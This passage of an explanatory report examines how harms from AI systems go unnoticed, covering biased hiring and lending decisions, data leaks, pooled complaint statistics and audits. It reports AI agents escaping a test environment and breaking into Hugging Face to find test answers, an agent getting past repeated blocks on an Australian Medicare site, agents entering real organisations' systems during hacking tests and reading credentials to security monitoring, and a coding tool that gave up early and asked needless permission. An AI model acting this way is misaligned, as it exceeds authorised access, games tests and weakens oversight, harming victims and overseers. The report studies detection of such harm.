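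When Mobley sued, his evidence was mostly his own record of rejections. In July 2024, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* ruled that it was enough for a claim of discriminatory effect to proceed, citing his complete lack of success and the speed of the overnight rejection. The record is far from proof, because an applicant with a 3% chance of passing each screening would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time if the outcomes were independent. With millions of people looking for work, many would have a record like Mobley's even if the software treated everyone fairly.

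To show bias, the claimants need to know how the software treated similar applicants of other ages. Workday and the employers that use its software hold that information, and claimants can generally demand it only after a court has let their case proceed. In May 2025, the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. The records of those applications contain the comparison the claimants need, but a single applicant could not have assembled it.

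Borrowers get slightly more information, because American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Applicants can use these reasons to correct a mistake, such as a repaid debt still listed as unpaid, but they can't tell from them whether the lender approved other people with the same finances.

Regulators can compare far more applicants than an individual can. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest's automated model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested the model for such effects. No court ruled on the allegations. Even an applicant who knew that the model used college default rates would have needed data on other borrowers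 to show that this produced a racial gap.

People may also be less inclined to question a decision made by an AI than one made by a person. In the first four experiments in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants who faced an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when an AI had made it than when a person had. If rejected applicants react the same way, they will be less likely to start the inquiry that could produce a comparison. But they may react differently when a real job is at stake.

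### When people do notice

People do contest skewed advice and decisions when they have something of their own to compare them with. The home-care recipients in Arkansas, for example, could compare their hours with the previous year's. A first-time applicant would have had no earlier figure and might have accepted the same number of hours.

A strong opinion can also help people notice biased advice. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with an assistant whose suggestions were secretly biased to be positive or negative. Most did not notice the bias until the researchers told them. One who did was writing a very critical review with an assistant that favoured praise, and said, "Even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively." Writers whose views were closer to the assistant's bias had less reason to notice it, and some drifted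 further in its direction.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer also helps. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on the whole, then showed them a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, participants kept their own answer about two thirds of the time. Working with the AI still made their own judgements more biased.

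Expertise seems to help users notice bad answers when they can test them, as the complaints from programmers in the study by Potts and Sudhof suggest. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update when the metrics showed no problem. But people often ask for advice because they don't know the subject. The woman who asked the careers chatbot about her salary would not have needed to ask if she had known what men were getting.

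## Data leaks and unauthorised actions that leave little trace

When an AI system shows someone's data to a stranger or enters a computer system without permission, the people harmed often have no evidence to examine, because their data and systems are still there and still work. A user who receives skewed advice at least has the advice to examine.

### Why nobody misses copied data

If an intruder copies a shop's customer records, the shop still has them, and the only trace may be a line in a log. The shop would soon notice if the records were deleted, because the next customer to log in would get an error.

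The damage from a data leak occurs later and away from the system that leaked. Suppose a thief copies the database behind the invented order page and sells it. Six months later, the buyer uses a customer's address and order history to write her a convincing refund notice, and she loses £400. She may tell her bank, but she has given the same address to dozens of companies, so neither she nor the bank can tell which one leaked it, and the shop never hears about the fraud.

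Nobody can undo a copy, either. The shop could restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't make a stranger forget a diagnosis or a home address. The exception is data that the owner can change. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face replaced the passwords and access tokens that the intruder had reached and advised its users to replace theirs. Replacing them makes the stolen copies useless, but this only helps if the owner learns of the theft before the thief has finished using them.

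### Records that could reveal a leak

Several kinds of record can show that data has gone somewhere it should not have, but different organisations hold them.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Which account opened which record, and when | The organisation that runs the system | An intruder who uses a real customer's account |
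| Network record | How much data left the system, and for what destination | The same organisation or its cloud provider | Small thefts, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Planted marker data | That somebody has used a record belonging to no real person | Whoever planted it | Thefts that leave out the marker, and copies that nobody uses |
| Agent transcript | What an AI agent did, and often its stated reasons | The developer, or the company running the agent | Nothing the agent did through its tools, but somebody has to search it |

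The shop could add marker data, such as an invented customer whose email address appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would then show that the customer list has leaked. A false password works in a similar way, because nobody has an honest reason to try it.

The number of markers matters if a thief takes only part of the data. If 10 of 100,000 customer records are markers, a thief who copies 1,000 records at random has only about a 10% chance of taking any. The shop would need about 300 markers to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, a marker alerts the shop only if the thief uses it.

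### ChatGPT's bug of March 2023

A bug in ChatGPT caused two data leaks. Users noticed one at once but apparently not the other. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company changed a server at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, which triggered a fault in an open-source library. The fault could cause one user's request to return data left over from another's. Usually this data was of the wrong type and the user got an error message, but occasionally it was of the expected type and ChatGPT displayed it as if it belonged to the user.

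Some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI shut the service down on the morning of March 20 after reports of the problem, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage*.

OpenAI found only "upon deeper investigation" that the bug had also exposed payment details, and announced this later in the week. For nine hours, some users could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and card type, expiry date and last four digits. This may have affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in those hours.

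Users see a list of their past conversations whenever they open ChatGPT, and most can recognise a title they never wrote. The payment details appeared only to someone who opened the subscription page, or a misdirected confirmation email, during those hours. The emails showed just a card type and four digits, which are easy to overlook. The person who could be harmed was the subscriber whose address appeared on a stranger's screen, and that subscriber saw nothing unusual.

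OpenAI believes that very few people's details actually reached anyone else. It combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify, so these subscribers learned of the exposure from OpenAI rather than from any damage. It could not rule out similar exposures before 20 March, although it had confirmed none. Its repairs included better logging to show when the fault occurs, which suggests that its earlier logs were not well suited to determining whether such exposures had happened.

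### Demonstrated flaws and known losses

Reports of leaks often concern data that somebody could have taken, and readers can easily mistake them for reports of theft. Researchers found vulnerabilities in GitHub Copilot that would have let an attacker obtain a developer's data, but finding them did not show that any attacker had done so. As far as anyone knows, these failures were latent.

Researchers obtained access tokens from Moltbook's exposed database, so at least one outside party had the data. The platform's logs may not show whether anyone less scrupulous accessed it earlier. If they recorded too little, the platform can't measure its losses even though it knows about the flaw.

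### Two companies and one intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The agents were not products in public use, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have. Both companies have published detailed accounts, which makes this the best-documented case of how people notice an intrusion by AI agents.

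Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its system for sorting security signals with language models linked several signals and flagged the intrusion. The agents had entered the company's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the last of their actions it recovered dates from Monday 13 July, so detection probably took about two days. Hugging Face then improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, so it may have lost time over that weekend.

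Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible or whether the agents had reached customers' data. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and had read some technical records of search queries. The company could identify what was accessed partly because it had retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they were using as a base. It matched about 17,600 actions against its platform's records. A victim with only its own logs might not have been able to tell what the agents had accessed.

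OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes three:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team observed an agent taking part in a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
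- **On 5 July**, after the agents' activity had crashed a software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that route and resumed the tests on 7 July.

People looked at the traces, and responders twice correctly blamed the agents, but they missed how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages, and concedes that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier reaction.

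This part of the account comes largely from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that began after all three warnings.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the tool's alarms, in which case the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the systems are safe.

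On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. According to OpenAI, this activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the alert that started the inquiry was partly luck. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

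OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence that the other lacked, and matching the two sets revealed the connection. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about two days after the first entry into its production systems, but OpenAI had only part of the evidence, so it took nine days from that entry to learn that its own agents were probably involved.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicine reached non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the access only when OpenAI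 told it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents the government released on 23 November. The timeline below is in Australian time.

| Period | Length | Who knew about the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody able to act, as far as is known |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI, whose email to the agency lay unread |
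| 11 to 15 September | About 4 days | OpenAI and the agency, which was checking the report |

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It may have spotted the activity slightly earlier, so the first two lengths of time are limits. Just under 83 days actually passed between the access and the email. Albanese's figure is 84 days because it combines an American date for the access with an Australian date for the email.

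The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline at 6 p.m. that day.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and the agency rated the impact as low. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion has to start from the developer's account of it. On 18 September the agency's security staff were still going through their logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described.

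The case also shows how little a company's statement about other incidents can rule out. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had not identified other activity as severe or as extensive as the Hugging Face intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). That may well have been true, since the Medicare access was much milder. But that access had happened almost six weeks earlier, and OpenAI does not appear to have found it by then.

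### How long each intrusion went unnoticed

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything.

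Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the search covered more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident took place in a single run, a random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three incidents.

Google's case is far less clear. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report on the Medicare portal, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. A brief mention in a local outlet is weak evidence, and it doesn't include enough information to calculate a detection lag.

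| Developer and victim | When it occurred in 2026 | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the victim was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9–13 July, in production systems from 11 July | Hugging Face, around 13 July | 20 July | It found the intrusion itself; OpenAI admitted its likely role on 20 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September; staff read the email on 11 September |
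| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not at first reach one of them |
| Google: three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an intrusion on its own. It is a technology company with an AI-assisted detection system, and the agents had taken thousands of actions on its machines. The Medicare agent only read some files during a brief visit. Hugging Face may therefore have noticed the intrusion because it was large and noisy, as well as because the company's defences were good.

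These victims would also have learned little from the aftermath. A criminal who steals data usually tries to use it, and the resulting fraud sometimes leads back to the source. These agents were looking for answers to a question or a test, not for data to sell, so their actions might never have had consequences that a victim would notice.

Most of the incidents came to light through someone else's disclosure. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing old activity after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's own account. One intrusion that its victim noticed thus led to the discovery of at least four others that their victims apparently had not noticed. This supports the approach of noticing harm and responding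 to it, provided the response includes a search for similar cases.

The searches were possible because the developers had kept transcripts of their own tests. Companies that run agents in their daily business may keep shorter records or none, and they have less reason to read any they keep. But deployed agents may break in less often. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

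### Harm that nobody knew about and harm that OpenAI knew about

Until August, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia knew about the Medicare access, so the harm was completely silent. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew but Services Australia did not, so the harm was still silent for the agency. OpenAI could control its own agents, but only the agency could repair the website.

These two delays have different remedies. Better monitoring or an earlier review of the transcripts could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the activity, but not the next 29, when the victims still had to be told. A staffed contact point would have helped with the second delay, as would a duty to inform victims promptly, though that duty would have applied only once OpenAI had found the activity.

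ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has since said that it wanted to give the agencies a complete account and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting has some merit, because a hasty report may be wrong and publicity about an unrepaired flaw can attract attackers.

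But a private message to the victim creates no publicity. Services Australia took the site offline about four days after reading the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had acted as quickly, the site would have been offline by mid-August. Instead the flaw stayed open for another four weeks, during which anyone else could have found it. Anthropic sent its notices three days after finding its incidents, while it was still investigating.

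The victim of a breach can also keep it quiet. Information Age's documents show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The prime minister's office first heard about the incident the next day, nine days after the email arrived.

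Undisclosed cases also make the public record look more complete than it is. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and six reports. Tom's Hardware points out that the reports left out the Medicare case, which OpenAI had known about for at least a month. The framework sets a slower process for cases that affect outsiders, so incidents with victims can be the last to become public.

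A deadline for telling victims would reduce this kind of delay, but if it ran from discovery, it would never start for a developer that never searched its transcripts. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look, about three months after the earliest one. Such a deadline would have given it no reason to look sooner.

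## From scattered complaints to an established harm

A single refused loan is little evidence of unfair treatment, because lenders turn people down for many ordinary reasons. A large number of refusals can reveal it, because they allow a comparison that applicants can't make when they see only their own case.

A hypothetical lender's scoring model treats people over 60 unfairly. They make up 10% of the lender's applicants but send 30 of the 100 complaints about refusals. If applicants of all ages were equally likely to complain, the chance of 30 or more complaints from this group would be less than one in a million. This comparison doesn't require any of the 30 to prove that their own refusal was a mistake.

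### What pooling needs

First, the complaints have to reach one place. Suppose the lender has ten branches and each receives ten complaints, three of them from people over 60. No branch manager would have much reason to worry, because three or more out of ten would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

The reports also have to be comparable, which here means that every complaint form asks for the applicant's age. And someone has to know the ages of all the applicants, because if 30% of them were over 60, it would be unremarkable for 30 out of 100 complaints to come from that group.

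*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a channel of this kind for AI. People report their own experiences with one particular system, and an administrator pools the reports and acts when they reveal a problem with the system as a whole. The administrator could be the developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body. American health agencies already run such a channel for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Dai and colleagues know of no public equivalent in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases are a poor substitute because they cover any AI system rather than a particular one, and they collect mostly news stories, which brings in the biases of the news.

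People sometimes connect scattered complaints informally on social media, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but Dai and colleagues point out that social media mainly brings up problems that are likely to go viral. An unremarkable flaw that affects a small group would be unlikely to spread that way.

The number of people exposed is often the hardest figure to get. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies self-driving cars as a rare exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven. For deepfake fraud, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the GitHub stars of eight open-source projects, which is a weak substitute because people can star a project without running it.

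### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned the comparison in the lender example into a statistical test. It needs each group's share of users, but not the total number of users. The test has five steps:

1. Define the groups, for example every combination of age band and sex. Groups may overlap.
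2. Find each group's share of users.
3. Choose β, the degree of over-representation to test for. With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users triggers an alarm only on strong evidence that it makes up more than 20% of reports.
4. Update the evidence for every group each time a report arrives.
5. Flag a group when its evidence passes a threshold that allows for both the repeated testing and the number of groups.

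An ordinary significance test is valid only if the analyst runs it once. An analyst who repeats it after every new report will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing is wrong.

One test that Dai and colleagues use avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from a group that makes up 10% of users, with β = 2. In this simplified version, the gambler's money grows by 40% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 10% when it doesn't. The gambler breaks even on average if the group sends exactly 20% of reports, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, and loses on average if it sends fewer.

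In a game that doesn't favour the gambler, the chance of turning £1 into £290 is at most one in 290, however long they play. A gambler who reaches £290 therefore has strong evidence that the group sends more than 20% of reports. If the group sends half of them, reaching £290 typically takes about 49 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

The £290 threshold comes from the correction for testing many groups. If an analyst tests 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, each group can have only a 29th of that chance, or one in 290. Testing ten times as many groups would raise the threshold to £2,900, but in this example the analyst would wait for only about 20 more reports, because the winnings multiply.

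A flagged group may simply complain more readily than others. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues compare how many reports a group sends for each harmful event with the average for all users. Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and the definitions give:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × (group's reports per harmful event / average reports per harmful event)

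If the last ratio is at most b, and the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then:

relative risk ≥ β / b

In their example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, meaning that the group sends at most 25% more reports per harmful event than average. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members experience harm at least 40% more often than the average user. An analyst can't calculate b from the reports alone and has to estimate it from other evidence or assume a value.

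### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues applied the method to VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With 29 groups and β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which had arrived by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, which had arrived by 8 May. Two other versions of the test, which count each group's reports, flagged the young men after 34 and 69 reports. Published studies only later confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

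The comparison somewhat favors the method because Dai and colleagues selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, knowing by then that this was the right condition to examine. An analyst in early 2021 would have needed a hint, such as the case studies doctors were then publishing. Even without a vaccine, young men develop myocarditis more often than most people, so their large share of the reports doesn't by itself show that the vaccine was the cause. To show that, an analyst would have to compare the number of cases with the number normally expected among young men.

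The mortgage test used real refusals but simulated reports. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applications that three large American lenders refused in 2019 and looked for groups in which applicants with healthy debt-to-income ratios were refused unusually often. They tested 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, and varied who sent reports. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

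| Who reports in the simulation | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 (one ordering gave no alarm within 40,000) | 1.98 |
| Everyone whose application failed | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
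| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The flagged groups had high rates of refusal among applicants with healthy ratios, even when most reports came from people with weak applications. This is encouraging because many real complaints will be mistaken. But raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait 11 to 26 times as long.

The test also did better than its guarantee. In the simulation where everyone reported, one group sent 2.3 times as many reports per harmful event as the average. With β = 1.8, the bound for such a group is 1.8 / 2.3, or about 0.78, so the group could have suffered less harm than average. Dai and colleagues knew that the true figure was high only because they had all the lenders' decisions, and an administrator with only reports could not have checked it.

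### When the harmed group does not know

Every simulated applicant knew they had been refused, and even in the least favourable simulation, one in ten applicants with healthy finances reported the refusal. Many people who suffer silent harms never learn that anything has happened.

Suppose a group suffers harm twice as often as average but sends half as many reports per harmful event. Its share of reports then equals its share of users (2 × 0.5 = 1), and the test finds nothing. The women who were given salary suggestions 5% too low by a careers chatbot would hardly ever report it, so their share of reports could be close to zero. The test might instead flag men who were complaining about something else, and mislead an investigator who relied on the reports.

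The method also compares groups with one another, so it can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. If a chatbot gives every user the same bad advice and all groups complain at the same rate, each group's share of reports will match its share of users.

Drug safety provides the best evidence on how many harms go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions never reached the reporting system.

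If every group under-reports equally, the comparison of shares is still valid but takes longer. At a reporting rate of 6%, the 61 reports that flagged young men would correspond to about 1,000 cases. The true number was probably much lower, since American rules require health professionals to report some reactions to vaccines and the COVID-19 vaccines attracted a lot of attention. If one group under-reports more than the others, waiting for more reports doesn't help, because its share will still be too low.

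### Rare injuries and common ones

How easily a harm emerges from pooled cases also depends on how common it is without the product. Suppose 5% of people have a certain problem anyway, and a product raises this to 5.5%. A researcher who compares users with non-users and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

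Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.055, which gives about 31,000 people in each group. The researcher also needs complete records for all of them, not just the ones who complained.

It takes far fewer cases to establish that a product causes an injury when that injury is otherwise very rare. The next table compares two hypothetical products, each with 10,000 users. The first raises the rate of a common problem from 5% to 5.5%, and the second causes an injury that normally affects one person in a million.

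| | Small rise in a common problem | Distinctive injury |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the product | 500 | 0.01 |
| Cases that occur | 550 | 3 |
| Additional people harmed | 50 | About 3 |
| Strength of the evidence | A full comparison with 10,000 non-users has about a 35% chance of detecting the rise | Three or more cases would occur by chance about once in 6 million times |

The first product harms far more people, but the second product's harm is much easier to detect. Rare injuries still require some caution, because an analyst who checks thousands of product-injury combinations will find some clusters by chance.

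Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, caused a distinctive injury in some daughters of women who took it while pregnant. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) examined eight young women with a cancer that doctors had almost never seen at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken the drug during pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had. Later that year, American regulators warned against using it in pregnancy. Eight cases were enough to raise the alarm, but the cancers appeared 15 to 22 years after the women were born.

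Merck's painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common, and many Vioxx users were older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to blame the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. A trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 people settled the question in 2004. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports that 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug only after five years on sale, even though it nearly doubled the risk, a much larger increase than the one in the table.

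AI systems can cause both observable and silent harms. Court filings that cite wholly invented decisions were presumably very rare before chatbots, so a judge who finds one today has good reason to suspect AI. Refused loans and modest salary offers were common long before AI, so if a system makes them slightly more common, no individual case stands out.

### The decline of Claude Code

Complaints about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026 show how hard it can be to establish that a product has got worse, even when thousands of expert users are watching. Developers said the tool had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the product; the underlying models had not changed.

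| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Somewhat worse code |

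InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the three changes as overlapping, but according to Anthropic's dates, only the first two overlapped, for about twelve days.

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared all but the most recent block of reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with a shrinking record of why it had made its earlier changes. The bug probably also made customers' usage allowances run out faster. Users reported that as a separate problem, which made the pattern harder to see.

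Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not tell the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Such complaints also often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, an earlier post about a real decline that lasted 56.5 hours in August 2025. A company that always receives some complaints of this kind has to detect an increase in them.

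Individual users could not easily tell whether a tool had got worse either. Suppose a coding tool's success rate falls from 70% to 67%. By the formula above, a user would need about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At 20 tasks a day, that would take about six months for each version.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), users exchanged anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts on X, GitHub and Reddit to work out what had changed. The most detailed analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had started reading less code before editing it. She also counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform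 complex engineering tasks* reports that this count rose from zero to about ten a day.

Unlike most users, Laurenzo had a record of the tool's behaviour before and after the decline, but her evidence was still open to dispute. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thought she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of the model's reasoning without reducing it. Laurenzo also dated the start of the shift to late February, before the first of the three changes, so those changes may not explain everything she saw.

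Anthropic at first replied that it had lowered the default effort in response to feedback and had told users, which was true but didn't account for the bug. Some users felt "gaslit", according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Muratcan Koylan, said the experience made people "start questioning the quality of your own work". Users who blame themselves for a tool's mistakes are less likely to report them.

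Anthropic's internal tests failed for a different reason in each case. Before the first change, they had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Several weeks of tests on the instruction to keep answers short found no decline because they did not include the evaluation that later revealed one.

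Specific reports and deliberate testing resolved the question. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the tool or posted examples that others could reproduce. Even with those reports, finding and confirming the cause of the bug took more than a week. The company then removed lines from the model's standing instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the instruction on length, and Anthropic withdrew that instruction.

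Claude Code's administrators might have found the bug sooner with better-structured reports. Dai and colleagues note that their groups need not be demographic, and give the example of patients who received the same batch of a medicine. The administrators could have grouped sessions by version, effort setting and idle time. If sessions resumed after an hour made up 5% of use but 20% of complaints (both figures are invented), they would have had reason to check the code that handled idle sessions, which they could not have learned from general complaints that Claude had got worse.

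Outside measurements of the decline are of limited use. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures barely differ, and they compare different models rather than Claude Code before and after the changes. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completion rates into one number.

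The complaints also came mainly from people who could judge the code. Kennedy warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws and would put them into working products. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ raised a similar problem with automated pipelines, where no one reads each answer and a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". Novices and people running such pipelines would have sent few reports, and Anthropic's account doesn't include how much faulty code they accepted before the fixes.

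## Searching for failures that nobody has reported

Auditors search for failures without waiting for complaints, so an audit might expose an unreported failure that pooling complaints would miss. Every audit needs something to compare the system's output with, and the main methods differ in where they get it.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
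| Re-checking a random sample against ground truth | The share of outputs that are wrong | A record of the right answers | Rare failures, unless the sample is large |
| Comparing outcomes with a group the AI does not serve | Damage that no single output reveals | Two similar groups, with the same records for both | Small effects |
| Sending paired inputs that differ in one attribute | Unequal treatment because of that attribute | Permission to run tests on the system | Bias that enters through some other variable |
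| Planting known errors | The share of errors that reviewers or monitors catch | Realistic errors, and a way to remove them afterwards | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Having an AI model read the logs | Failures scattered through more text than people can read | Logs, and a clear definition of failure | Errors the reviewing model would make itself |

Random re-checking is the most direct way to measure a failure rate. An auditor who checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are wrong, because if 1% were wrong, a sample that size would be error-free only about one time in 20. A product with a million outputs could still have thousands of errors.

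Deciding beforehand what result will count as a problem makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study of community health workers in Rwanda, has independent Kinyarwanda speakers compare a random 20% of recorded consultations with the machine transcripts. An error rate of 15% or more triggers a response.

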